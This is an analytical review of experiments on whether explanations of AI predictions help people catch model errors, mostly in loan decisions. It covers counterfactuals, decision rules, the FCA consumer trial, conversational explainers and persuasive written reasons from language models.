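| Recommendation | Confidence | Was the model right? | People who followed it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | High | Yes | 90 |
| Reject | High | Yes | 85 |
| Accept | Low | Yes | 71 |
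| Accept | Low | Yes | 56 |
| Reject | Low | Yes | 44 |
| Accept | Low | No | 72 |
| Reject | High | No | 73 |
| Accept | High | No | 85 |

On average, people followed 77 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 69 per cent of the right ones. They made the right decision 52 per cent of the time, little better than chance. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right 62.5 per cent of the time.

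The choice of loans partly explains this poor result. Two of the four high-confidence recommendations were wrong, compared with one of the four low-confidence ones. A participant who accepted every high-confidence recommendation and reversed every low-confidence one would have been right on only three of the eight loans. The practice loans followed the same pattern, but participants had only eight examples to learn it from, and the screen showed the model's accuracy as 83 per cent. Participants who trusted a high score were therefore using the information sensibly, even though it misled them.

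Over the eight loans, the average participant rejected about 1.5 correct recommendations and followed about 2.3 wrong ones. On the high-confidence loans, people were right 54 per cent of the time and the model 50 per cent. On the low-confidence loans, people were right only 50 per cent of the time and the model 75 per cent, because people rejected 43 per cent of its correct recommendations. None of the explanations significantly changed how people responded to high or low confidence.

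Even the strong association with confidence has more than one possible cause. Cau and Spano did not show the same loan with different scores, so the high-confidence loans may have been the ones that were easier to judge from the application alone. The scores were also hard to interpret. They came from a measure of the model's uncertainty, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, and the low ones ranged from 9 to 43 per cent. If 9 per cent were the chance that a yes-or-no prediction was right, the opposite prediction would be right 91 per cent of the time.

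Participants also ranked the parts of the screen by how much each had mattered to their decisions. They put the application first, the explanation second and the information about the model third. When confidence was high, which was also when they were most likely to accept an error, they ranked the explanation last, behind the information about the model.

### Did counterfactuals help with the wrong predictions?

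After the planned tests, Cau and Spano examined whether each explanation's effect differed between right and wrong predictions. Counterfactuals stood out, but the paper's account of their effect is contradictory. It reports that they increased reliance on right predictions but tended to reduce accuracy on those predictions. Following a right prediction is the same as deciding correctly, so reliance and accuracy cannot move in opposite directions here.

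The regression coefficients are consistent with a simpler interpretation, that counterfactuals helped people reject wrong predictions without making them doubt right ones. In the analysis of accuracy, counterfactuals have a coefficient of +0.87, with an adjustment of −0.84 when the prediction is right. If wrong predictions are the reference category, as the labels suggest, the effect of counterfactuals is +0.87 for wrong predictions and practically zero (0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03) for right ones.

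The analysis of reliance supports this. When a prediction is wrong, people are more accurate if they follow the model less, so an effect of +0.87 on accuracy is an effect of −0.87 on reliance. The effects on reliance for right and wrong predictions should then differ by 0.03 + 0.87 = 0.90, close to the +0.98 that Cau and Spano report. They interpreted this difference as a sign that people followed more of the right predictions, but it could equally result from people following fewer of the wrong ones.

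An effect of this size would matter to a lender. A coefficient of 0.87 multiplies the odds by 2.4, which would raise the share of wrong predictions that people reject from, say, 20 to 37 per cent, though they would still accept most of them.

The evidence for the effect is much weaker than its size suggests. It comes from 144 decisions, in which 48 people each judged three wrong predictions, and the counterfactuals may have been unusually revealing for those three loans. The analysis also tested several explanations on three outcomes (accuracy, reliance and perceived difficulty), so some low p-values were likely to occur by chance. The coefficient of +0.87 has a p-value of .0015, but the coefficient of −0.84 that distinguishes right predictions from wrong ones has a p-value of .013, which would not have passed the paper's threshold.

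The choice of comparison group also matters. Cau and Spano describe the people who saw only the application as their baseline. If the regression uses that group too, the coefficient combines the effect of the counterfactuals with that of seeing a recommendation, a confidence score and an accuracy figure. A new experiment could settle the question by comparing counterfactuals with the recommendation alone, on many more wrong predictions. A two-stage design, like the one in the loan experiment of *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), would also show how many errors people avoided at first and then accepted.

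It is also unclear what kind of error the counterfactuals would have exposed, because the three wrong predictions came from real records with no indication of why the model had failed. In the FCA's trial with consumers, researchers used errors of known types. Participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature-based explanations, so if the effect is real, a lender would not find it by asking staff which explanation they prefer.

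### Does the effect depend on who is reading?

Cau and Spano measured how much participants enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, using six statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems", and divided them at the median score. In the loan experiment, the two halves were almost equally accurate when they had explanations (p = .78) and found the task about equally difficult (p = .47). The similar accuracy is unexpected, because people who like thinking would seem likely to study an explanation more closely and so catch more errors. Some earlier experiments on nutrition advice and other everyday tasks had found that people with a high need for cognition performed better or learned more.

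In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) reanalysed part of the loan data together with data from an experiment on screening job applicants, for a total of 242 people. They compared local explanations, which show how each fact affected one prediction, with model-centric ones, which present rules or describe the model's general behaviour. When the model was right, local explanations were associated with better decisions (p = .03).

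When the model was wrong and its confidence was low, local explanations were associated with less overreliance among people with a lower need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking less. They were associated with more overreliance among people who enjoy it more, possibly because these people use the details to justify the model's answer.

The percentages in the paper's text do not match its regression table, so the table below gives both sets. The percentages on the right are calculated from the regression coefficients, which use the job-screening task as the baseline.

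| Need for cognition | Wrong predictions followed, according to the text | Wrong predictions followed, according to the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 28% with model-centric, 11% with local | 81% with model-centric, 62% with local |
| High | 17% with model-centric, 24% with local | 67% with model-centric, 80% with local |

The differences go in the same direction in both versions, but the rates at which people accepted an error are very different. The regression figures are more plausible because, in the original loan experiment, 72 per cent of participants followed the one wrong recommendation that had low confidence.

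The crossover is based on 133 decisions and has a p-value of .041. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its odds ratio, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about 1.1 to about 25, so the data are compatible with almost no interaction or a very large one. The drop in overreliance among people with a low need for cognition is not significant on its own (p = .10). The reanalysis also had no group without explanations, so even if the pattern is real, it may have arisen because model-centric explanations increased overreliance rather than because local explanations reduced it.

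A bank has no good reason to choose explanations according to its officers' personalities until the interaction between personality and explanation appears again in new data. Cau and Spano suggest that future systems might tailor explanations this way, but they looked for the interaction in data they had already collected, after one of the two experiments had found no overall effect of the personality trait.

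### Counterfactuals in another kind of risk judgement

The best available check on the counterfactual result is a study of predictions about whether criminal defendants would reoffend. *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) used Green and Chen's method and had 559 participants each rate 30 defendants from 0 to 10. The model's AUC was 0.68, slightly below the loan model's.

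One group worked without the model and another saw only its score. Two groups also saw the facts that had raised or lowered the score: one saw all of them, and the other saw just the most influential in each direction. Two more groups saw three counterfactuals from DiCE. The "diverse" counterfactuals could change any of the model's six facts, while the "selective" ones could change only age, prior convictions and the seriousness of the charge.

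Ibrahim and colleagues measured how much of the gap between unaided people and the model each aid closed. The score alone closed 56 per cent, the full list of facts 54 per cent and diverse counterfactuals 45 per cent. A selective list of facts closed 47 per cent, and selective counterfactuals 38 per cent. No explanation closed significantly more of the gap than the score alone.

The results differed when Ibrahim and colleagues looked only at cases where the model had wrongly predicted whether someone would reoffend. In those cases, people shown diverse counterfactuals did better than people shown only the score (p < .05), and no other explanation helped. The diverse counterfactuals group was also the only one whose ratings of the model's accuracy matched how well it had performed for them.

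This resembles the pattern in Cau and Spano's loan data, and both experiments used the same program to produce the counterfactuals. But people who answer on a scale can score better on the model's errors without recognizing any of them, because moving every answer towards the middle raises their score whenever the model is wrong and lowers it whenever the model is right. For example, if the model puts a defendant's risk at 80 per cent and a participant always moves such estimates to 60, the participant's score by Green and Chen's formula rises from 0.36 to 0.64 if the defendant does not reoffend and falls from 0.96 to 0.84 if he does.

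Counterfactuals might well encourage this, because they show people how small a change would have reversed the prediction. One participant described lowering the estimate whenever a defendant was close to the age at which the model would have given a lower score. The results also fit this explanation, since people with diverse counterfactuals did better on the model's errors but no better overall. In the loan experiment, participants could only accept or reject the model's prediction, and more caution of this kind should have led them to reject more correct predictions too. The coefficients show no sign that they did, which slightly supports a real ability to spot errors, subject to all the doubts about those 144 decisions.

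Some participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study ignored the counterfactuals because they involved implausible changes, such as very high numbers of convictions or extreme differences in age. Similarly, a counterfactual that makes Elena 30 years older gives an officer nothing to check, unlike one in which she has one late payment instead of two. Other participants complained that the counterfactuals showed how the model could have decided differently, but not why it decided as it did.

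### Overrides that have nothing to do with accuracy

An explanation can also lead people to reject a prediction they believe is accurate. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender, according to Harvard Business School. They were more likely to override the most profitable recommendation when an explanation revealed that the model had penalized borrowers for being female or non-White. Scoring decisions only by repayment would count many of these overrides as mistakes, although the participants may have cared more about fairness than money.

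Other participants asked for the model's predictions but avoided its explanations when their bonuses depended on repayment, because they preferred not to know what the explanations would show. They avoided explanations less when Chan presented them as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details. The other loan experiments could not have detected this behaviour because they showed the explanation whether or not people wanted it. If bank officers have to click to open an explanation, some may leave it closed for the same reason.

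In a second experiment, Chan found that people undervalued explanations even when these complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate. Most of the other participants had no private information, but loan officers often have some. An officer who has heard about Elena's new job needs to know whether the model has already counted it. If the explanation lists only nine months in her current post, the officer can treat the new contract as a reason to lower the estimate of 23 per cent. If the model has already used the higher salary, lowering the estimate again would count it twice.

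## Which kinds of error become easier or harder to see when the model's logic is shown?

Belton and colleagues planted the errors in their trial for the FCA, so they could compare how often people caught each type. Showing how the model had reached its decision made a false data entry slightly easier to catch but flaws in the model's logic much harder to catch.

### Five decisions and four letters

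The trial recruited 8,860 UK adults through Prolific. Each person imagined applying for a credit card and read a profile they were told to treat as true. They then read a letter from the lender giving its decision and explaining the algorithm's part in it. They could accept the decision, challenge it or answer "I don't know". The researchers warned everyone that the algorithm could make errors, and paid them for each correct answer.

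The decisions came from a simple decision tree, which the researchers built from FCA credit files to predict whether someone would miss a scheduled payment in the next 12 months. The profiles listed six facts: recent debt-collection accounts, recent late payments, the share of credit already paid off, the share of the credit limit in use, income, and total card limit. A tree uses only some of these facts for any one applicant, because each answer determines which question comes next.

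The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of letter:

- data only: all six facts, with the source of each and the average among past applicants, but no indication of which ones the model had used
- features: only the facts the model had used, with the importance of each and whether it had raised or lowered the chance of approval
- combined: the features letter plus the sources and averages
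- combined with rule: the combined letter plus the exact rule that had produced the decision.

Everyone judged the same five decisions, in random order. The table's data-only column gives the percentage of people who judged each decision correctly. The other columns give the change from that figure in percentage points, adjusted for age and sex.

| Decision | Data only | Features | Combined | Combined with rule |
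|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right approval | 96 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Right rejection | 94 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong rejection: false data entry | 92 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Wrong rejection: overreliance on one fact | 77 | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Wrong rejection: relevant fact ignored | 51 | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five | 82 | −3 | −4 | −7 |

Nearly everyone accepted the correct decisions whichever letter they read, so the explanations did not make people hesitate to accept them. The fall in overall accuracy came entirely from the two logic errors, so it depends on the mix of errors the researchers chose. If all three wrong rejections had been due to false entries, the features letter would have led to slightly higher accuracy.

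The group that saw only the data, and not the model's logic, caught the most logic errors. They could not have found the flaws by inspecting the model, so they probably judged the applicants instead. In the case where the model ignored a relevant fact, the applicant earned £280,000 a year, and about half of this group thought the model should not have rejected them.

### The same letter exposes one error and hides another

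In the overreliance case, the applicant earns £180,000, has no late payments and uses 11 per cent of the available credit, but has one debt-collection account. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces the letters. The letter with the rule has a one-row table that compares the applicant's one debt-collection account with an average of 0.10 and marks this fact as the most important. The rule below the table is to reject the application if the number of such accounts is greater than 0.5.

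A participant who compares the letter with the profile finds one debt-collection account in both. That is above the rule's threshold of 0.5, so the lender followed the rule in rejecting the application. To catch the error, the participant has to ask whether a single debt-collection account should outweigh a very high income and an otherwise clean record. The income is in the profile but not in the letter, because the model did not use it.

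The false-entry case uses the same table and rule but a different profile, in which the applicant earns £40,000 and has no debt-collection accounts. Comparing the letter with the profile now reveals a 1 in the letter where the profile has a 0. Among people who read this letter, 93 per cent challenged the false entry and 59 per cent challenged the flawed rule.

In Elena's case, a rule on the loan officer's screen could likewise lead the officer to verify her late payments and card use, but give no reason to think about her savings.

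The trial's cleanest comparison is between the two combined letters, because they differ only in whether they include the rule. Adding the rule lowered the share of people who challenged the false entry from 95 to 93 per cent, overreliance on one fact from 71 to 59 per cent, and the ignored fact from 36 to 31 per cent. Comparisons with the data-only letter are harder to interpret because it showed the applicant's income next to an average of £43,166, which may have drawn attention to the fact that made the rejection look wrong.

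### How far the results apply to loan officers

The participants were consumers judging decisions about themselves, and a rejected applicant has more reason to look for a mistake than an officer reviewing many files. They also had a profile they knew to be true. An officer has only the lender's record, so the high detection rate for the false entry applies to officers only when they have something to compare the record with.

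The trial had no group without an explanation, because Belton and colleagues thought it would be uninformative to ask people to judge a decision they knew nothing about. It therefore cannot show whether any of the letters was better than none. Officers see the application anyway, so for them the data-only letter is probably the closest match to having no explanation. No one judged the applications before seeing the lender's decision, so RSR cannot be calculated. Some people who failed to challenge an error may have answered "I don't know" rather than accepted it.

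Participants also had unusually good reason to expect errors, because three of the five decisions were wrong and everyone had read the warning. People who rarely see errors and have had no warning would probably catch fewer of them. All three errors were among the four rejections, so the trial provides no evidence on wrong approvals, which cost Elena's bank four times as much as wrong rejections.

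Each type of error appeared in only one case, so the gap between 92 and 51 per cent may partly reflect the particular applicants. The applicant who earned £280,000 had a recent late payment, had paid off only 2 per cent of their credit and was using 80 per cent of a £2,000 limit. Someone might reasonably expect that person to miss another payment whatever they earned. The applicant was hypothetical and had no repayment record, so the researchers used their own prediction as the right answer. The comparisons between letters are more reliable, because large random groups judged the same applicants.

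### Checking an entry and judging a model

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give a formal account of why the two kinds of error differ. A lender approves a loan if the model's estimate of the chance of repayment is above a threshold, τ. By its own policy, it ought to approve the loan if the true chance is above τ:

actual decision: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

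warranted decision: approve if p(x) > τ

A document can prove that an entry is false, meaning that the data on record differ from the applicant's true data. Flawed logic means that the model's estimate of the chance of repayment for someone with given data differs from the true chance, which nobody can observe.

Elena's bank sets the threshold τ at 80 per cent. Removing the late payment that is not hers raises the estimate above that threshold, so the bank should approve her loan by its own rule. Learning that the model ignores her savings does not show whether she belongs above or below the threshold.

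Freiesleben and colleagues argue that standard explanations, even when combined with sound intuitions about lending, can show only that a model is wrong somewhere near the applicant's case. For example, an explanation might show that asking for a larger loan would make approval more likely. If that makes no sense, the model must be wrong about some similar applications, but it may still be right about this one. A reviewer has stronger grounds for reversing a decision if the model neglected relevant facts that would change the outcome. But the reviewer then has to know how much those facts matter, which an explanation of the model does not show.

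In the FCA trial, the effect on false entries was larger when measured by the reasons participants gave than by the two-point rise in challenges. People who challenged a decision then chose a reason from a list. Among those who challenged the rejection based on the false entry, 69 per cent of the data-only group correctly chose wrong data, compared with 78 to 80 per cent of the other groups. Multiplied by the share who challenged, these figures mean that about 64 per cent of everyone in the data-only group both challenged the rejection and identified the error, compared with 73 to 76 per cent in the other groups. Many of the 92 per cent of the data-only group who challenged this rejection had therefore not recognized the false entry, and may just have thought the applicant looked creditworthy.

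The pattern reversed for the ignored income. About 31 per cent of the data-only group both challenged the rejection and said the model had left out something important, compared with 14 to 17 per cent of the groups that saw the logic. When the model relied too heavily on one fact, few people in any group identified that error, but most of those who challenged the decision chose the closely related answer that the model had ignored important information. Identifying the error matters because, under the terms in the letters, the lender would reconsider a decision only if the applicant gave a valid reason.

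An explanation may not be the best way to find a false entry. Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that counterfactuals are inefficient for this purpose. Telling Elena she would have been approved with one fewer late payment could lead her to check her payment history, but not to find a mistake in her recorded income. Asking her to confirm every entry would cover both.

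### Greater confidence, fewer errors caught

Participants who saw the model's logic felt better equipped. In the data-only group, 62 per cent said they had enough information, and the figure was 12 to 16 points higher in the other groups. In the data-only group, 72 per cent also said they would be confident disagreeing with a decision they thought was wrong, and this figure was 4 to 6 points higher in the other groups.

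People who saw the logic also understood the model better. In the data-only group, 67 per cent could identify which change to an application was most likely to get it accepted, and the share was 16 to 18 points higher among those shown the logic. Evidently, people can know which facts drive a model's decisions without knowing whether those facts should.

The gap between confidence and performance does not clearly show overconfidence, because the question was about decisions the person already thought were wrong. Someone can be willing to disagree with a lender without having noticed anything to disagree with. Still, a lender that chose its letter by asking people which one gave them enough information would have picked the one with the rule, which produced the worst decisions.

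The rule also seems to have confused people about who makes the decision. All the letters explained that the algorithm only flags risky applications for staff to look at. In the data-only group, 46 per cent correctly described this role, but the share was 12 points lower among people shown the rule. This may be because the rule ended with an instruction to accept or reject the application, which made it look as if the algorithm decides.

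### Noticing a flaw without correcting it

People can spot some flaws in a model's logic from a list of its inputs. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested whether people notice when a loan model is biased against women. They took past loans from the American website Prosper and assigned each borrower an invented gender, so that women were late with their payments more often than men. One model used gender directly, and another used the borrower's university, which in some cases was a women's college.

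In the first round, each of the 350 participants predicted whether ten applicants would repay on time. The model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. Some participants also saw how much each fact contributed to the prediction.

When the model used gender, these explanations made people more likely to recognize that it was unfair. When it used university, they did not significantly change how fair people thought it was. The chart showed that a college had counted against the applicant, but participants had to connect the college with gender themselves. They became more likely to call this model unfair after the researchers told them that it was biased and which colleges were associated with women.

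Explanations made people's decisions less fair in both versions. Participants who saw them predicted on-time repayment for fewer women, which brought their answers closer to the model's. This happened even when gender was on the chart and people were more likely to notice the bias. Their accuracy improved only because Goyal and colleagues had built the link between gender and repayment into the data, so copying the model's bias produced more correct answers.

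In Chan's experiment, by contrast, revealing this kind of bias led to more overrides. The results may differ because Chan's participants decided on loans, while those in the Prosper experiment predicted who would repay. A person can think it unfair to use gender in lending and still think it helps predict repayment.

### Too much to read, or the wrong thing to check?

Belton and colleagues had not expected the effects to depend on the type of error, and they proposed two hypotheses afterwards. One is that the more information people have to review, the harder a mistake is to spot. This could explain the result for the false entry. The data-only letter gave 18 items (three details about each of six facts), while the features letter for that case had three and the combined letter had five.

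The other hypothesis, about confirmatory information, is that describing the model's logic may encourage people to check whether the lender followed it instead of asking whether the logic is sound. This could explain the logic errors and fits the harm done by adding the rule.

The amount of information cannot explain the whole pattern. With the ignored income, fewer people caught the error when they read the features letter, which had 12 items, than when they read the data-only letter, which had 18. With the false entry, adding one sentence to the five-item combined letter removed most of its small advantage, though it was still far shorter than the data-only letter.

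Belton and colleagues cite an older paper, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), in support of the salience hypothesis. In its four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw how the model calculated them. The simplest version of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000.

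This formula works well for ordinary apartments but badly for unusual ones. For an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, it predicts about $1.5 million because it doesn't account for the small number of bedrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who could not. Whether the model used two facts or eight had no strong effect on how well people corrected its mistakes.

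In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they learned about the model, and seeing the formula did no measurable harm. The harm returned in the fourth experiment, where participants did not make their own estimates first, but it largely disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to information overload. In support of this, people who saw the full eight-fact formula made the worst predictions for ordinary apartments in the first two experiments. But the fourth experiment used only the two-fact formula, which is short, and it still made people worse at correcting mistakes. The confirmatory hypothesis fits at least as well. Someone who sees the formula can verify that three bathrooms add $1,050,000 without wondering who would want three bathrooms with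 one bedroom. Someone who has already priced the apartment can compare the model's answer with their own estimate.

To tell the hypotheses apart, a new trial would have to vary the amount of information separately from whether it describes the model's logic. One letter could contain the rule and almost nothing else, while another could add irrelevant facts to the data-only letter. If the amount of information is the problem, the added facts should make every type of error harder to find, and the short rule should make little difference. If people are checking whether the decision follows the rule, the short rule should make flawed logic harder to notice but leave false entries easy to find.

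Another group could decide whether the applicant deserved credit before seeing the rule. If the rule hinders people by replacing their own judgement, deciding first should help, as it seems to have done with the apartments. The test would need several applicants for each type of error, including some whom the model wrongly approved.

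## Does it help to question the model in conversation or read its written reasons?

Participants in the FCA trial each read a fixed letter, regardless of what they wanted to know. A loan officer who can question the system might ask why it recommended rejecting Elena, then what would have changed the recommendation and how much her short time in the job counted. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* argues for dialogue because people need different information, and a single kind of explanation rarely meets all those needs.

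The officer still has to ask useful questions, and Chan's participants undervalued explanations that would have improved their decisions. The answers may also persuade the officer because they are fluent, even though a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write equally fluent reasons for a right prediction and a wrong one. A clear and ready answer is some evidence that a colleague understands, but much weaker evidence that a language model does.

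Asking for advice doesn't seem to make people more critical of it either. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) chose difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong and gave them to 3,132 people, who could decline to answer. People with access to the AI hardly ever declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. This happened whether participants requested the advice or were simply shown it. Rewarding accuracy and penalizing errors reduced the effect but did not remove it. For an officer, saying "I don't know" means ringing the applicant or asking for another document, which is how they would learn about Elena's new job.

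### Ten loans and five screens

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* tested dialogue on loan decisions with 306 people. Each judged ten applications, containing eleven facts apiece, before and after seeing the model's recommendation. The model was right on seven of the ten. About 61 people used each of five screens:

- **Advice only:** the recommendation with no explanation.
- **Dashboard:** five explanations under separate tabs.
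- **Scripted chat:** the same five explanations in a chat window, where people chose questions from buttons and menus.
- **Evaluative chat:** the scripted chat, with prompts about the three facts that the participant had called most important in their first decision.
- **Agent:** a chat in which people typed their own questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4 chose an explanation program, ran it and described the result.

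The five explanations were a SHAP chart, the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, the path through a decision tree, a graph of how one fact affects predictions in general, and a tool for editing the application and running the model again. People using a chat had to view at least two of them before moving on.

In the table, RAIR is how often people accepted the model's corrections, and RSR is how often they rejected its errors. The two columns for predictions followed are calculated from the published accuracy and agreement figures, and rounding could shift them by up to about two points.

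| Screen | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy (%) | Right predictions followed (%) | Wrong predictions followed (%) | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62 | 76 | 70 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65 | 86 | 85 | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67 | 90 | 87 | 52 |
| Evaluative chat | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64 | 85 | 85 | 45 |
| Agent | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63 | 87 | 93 | 62 |

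RSR was significantly lower in all four groups with explanations than in the advice-only group, and lower with the agent than with the dashboard. The evidence that explanations helped people accept good corrections is weaker. Only the scripted chat raised RAIR significantly, and the overall test for RAIR (p = .026) did not meet the researchers' stricter threshold of .0125. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .059).

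Overall, people deferred to the model more but didn't judge it better. With advice alone, they followed right predictions slightly more often than wrong ones. With the dashboard or either scripted version of the chat, they followed both at almost the same rate. With the agent, they followed wrong predictions more often than right ones, though this difference may be due to chance.

Agent users corrected fewer of the model's wrong predictions than people with advice alone, but they also overrode fewer correct ones, so the two groups were almost equally accurate. Over ten loans, the average person with advice alone made 0.9 correct overrides and 1.7 mistaken ones, while the average agent user made 0.2 and 0.9. The agent users therefore made 0.7 fewer correct overrides and 0.8 fewer mistaken ones, which left them about one percentage point more accurate. Someone who accepted every recommendation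 would have scored 70 per cent, more than the average in any group.

The agent users also spent 40 minutes longer on the session than the advice-only group. Session time includes the tutorial and questionnaires, but a lender would struggle to justify even a few extra minutes per file for a one-point gain that could be due to chance.

RSR is a noisy measure for any one person here, because each person saw only three wrong predictions. But the drop between groups is large, and the rates at which people followed wrong predictions, which don't depend on first answers, show the same pattern.

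The effect is also much clearer than in the earlier experiments with static explanations. One possible reason is that people could look at several displays for each loan. A SHAP chart, a decision path and a counterfactual can seem like three separate reasons to believe a prediction, although they all describe the same model.

### Did people think they understood the model?

The researchers suggest that the explanations gave people an "illusion of explanatory depth", the feeling of understanding how something works better than one does. People with the dashboard or either scripted version of the chat rated the system as more understandable and predictable than the advice-only group did. In exploratory analyses, people who reported more understanding and trust also relied more on wrong advice.

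The agent users fit this account less well. They followed wrong advice more often than any other group, yet their trust ratings were slightly lower than those of the other groups with explanations. The three facts they named as most important to their own decisions also matched the model's ranking less closely. They seem to have adopted the model's answers but not its reasons, which looks more like simple deference than a false sense of understanding.

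The conversations were also limited to questions about the model. Elena's officer could ask whether the model would approve her with one late payment instead of two, and the editing tool would return "yes". The officer could not find out whether both late payments were hers, because all five explanations describe the model and none uses a bank statement. Even a perfectly designed chat could only have helped people notice reasoning that looked wrong, and the FCA trial suggests that showing people a model's logic can make flawed reasoning harder to catch.

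The researchers added the agent only after preregistering the rest of the experiment. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current language model would probably choose explanations better and describe them more accurately. But if a prediction is based on a false record, explaining it more accurately would not correct the record. An agent that could compare the application with the applicant's bank statements might catch that error, but the experiment did not test such an agent.

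### Written reasons without a conversation

Experiments with one-off written reasons help separate the effect of fluent prose from the effect of asking questions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 320 people predicted either whether an adult earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. All saw a prediction from GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. Three groups on each task also saw its reasons, which the researchers had asked it to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

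None of the explanation styles changed accuracy significantly. People followed the predictions more often with neutral reasons than with no reasons (p = .03). In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase with explanations came from people following wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive text raised reliance less, perhaps because people found its exaggerations unconvincing. Neutral reasons had the clearest effect on reliance, so lenders cannot assume that a neutral tone will keep people from following wrong predictions.

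SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2 per cent of an AI's errors when they read a fluent explanation and 37.5 per cent when they saw its estimated chance of being right. The gap is large but uncertain, because the researchers reported in an August 2026 revision that error correction did not differ significantly across the four kinds of support they tested (p = .055).

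### Reasons for rejecting a proposal

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest field experiment on written reasons. The task was closer to lending, because evaluators had to choose which applicants could continue. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects with a social purpose, and recruited 228 people to screen 48 proposals from a competition on access to healthcare. Seventy-two were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates, and the other 156 were students or recent graduates.

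GPT-4 assessed each of the 48 proposals against five criteria and recommended passing 20. Each evaluator screened some proposals in each of two conditions, drawn at random from three: no AI, only a recommendation to pass or fail, or a recommendation with written reasons of about 200 words per criterion. In every condition, a countdown gave evaluators two and a half minutes per proposal, which left little time for checking.

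Evaluators without AI made the same decision as GPT-4 in 54 per cent of cases. Agreement rose to 73 per cent when they saw only its recommendation and 75 per cent when they also saw its reasons. Most of the increase therefore came from the recommendation, though adding reasons made a larger difference for some rejections than it did overall.

MIT Solve's staff considered three of the criteria objective, such as whether the project had reached the prototype stage. They considered the other two subjective: whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to send to an outside reviewer. The table shows how often evaluators rejected proposals that GPT-4 had recommended rejecting based on each type of criterion, calculated from Lane and colleagues' simplest estimates.

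| GPT-4's ground for rejection | No AI (%) | Bare recommendation (%) | With reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 59 | 82 | 79 |
| Subjective | 24 | 44 | 56 |

The reasons made no significant difference when evaluators had a fact to check, but they did matter for subjective criteria, where evaluators on their own usually disagreed with GPT-4. Domain experts responded to the reasons much as other evaluators did. In lending, the closest parallel might be judging whether a small firm's business plan is credible, since the loan officer can't look up the answer.

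GPT-4's reasons also differed from the explanations in the loan experiment, where the agent described the output of programs that had analysed a separate credit model. In the screening experiment, GPT-4 produced both the recommendation and the reasons for it. Lane and colleagues caution that such reasons are plausible text and do not show how the model reached its recommendation. An evaluator who finds a gap in the written argument has therefore not necessarily found a flaw in the model's logic.

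More agreement with GPT-4 would be welcome if its judgements were better than people's, but the published accounts of this experiment differ on which groups made better decisions. In the first version, the group given recommendations without reasons selected better proposals, as rated by outside judges, than either of the other groups. In a later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), both AI groups outperformed people without AI. In all versions, adding reasons to the recommendations did not improve the decisions.

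*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes the newest version, which compares the decisions with an expert panel's. Written reasons substantially increased wrongful rejections and reduced "productive overrides", in which an evaluator rightly goes against the AI. The panel's opinion is a weaker standard than a loan's repayment record, because nobody knows how the rejected projects would have turned out. Still, wrongful rejections are the errors a lender is least likely to discover.

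The researchers attribute the harm to people reading the reasons instead of checking the proposal. Part of their evidence is that when GPT-4 gave reasons for rejecting a proposal on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked the mouse more were more likely to override GPT-4. Closer inspection may have led to the overrides, or evaluators who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have clicked more to look for support.

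### Would it help to argue both sides?

These systems mostly argued for a single answer. Dialogue might work better if the system set out the case for and against a loan, or challenged whichever decision the officer preferred. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the researchers who ran the screening experiment propose testing explanations that give reasons on both sides. The approach draws on evaluative AI, a framework in which the system supplies evidence for and against possible decisions and leaves the choice to the person.

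*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* partly tested this idea with its evaluative chat. For example, if an officer named savings, income and late payments as the facts that mattered, the chat would offer to show how each affected the model's predictions. After showing a SHAP chart, it would display a message about how those three facts figured in the explanation. The researchers hoped the comparison would make people examine both their own reasoning and the model's.

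This chat did not significantly change trust or reliance compared with the ordinary scripted chat. RSR was 0.26, compared with 0.23 for the scripted chat, and RAIR was 0.52, compared with 0.60. But this chat never argued against the recommendation, which stayed on screen throughout. An officer who learned that the model gave savings no weight could have concluded either that the model was flawed or that savings did not matter. The result is evidence against this design, but weaker evidence against one that argues openly for both approval and rejection.

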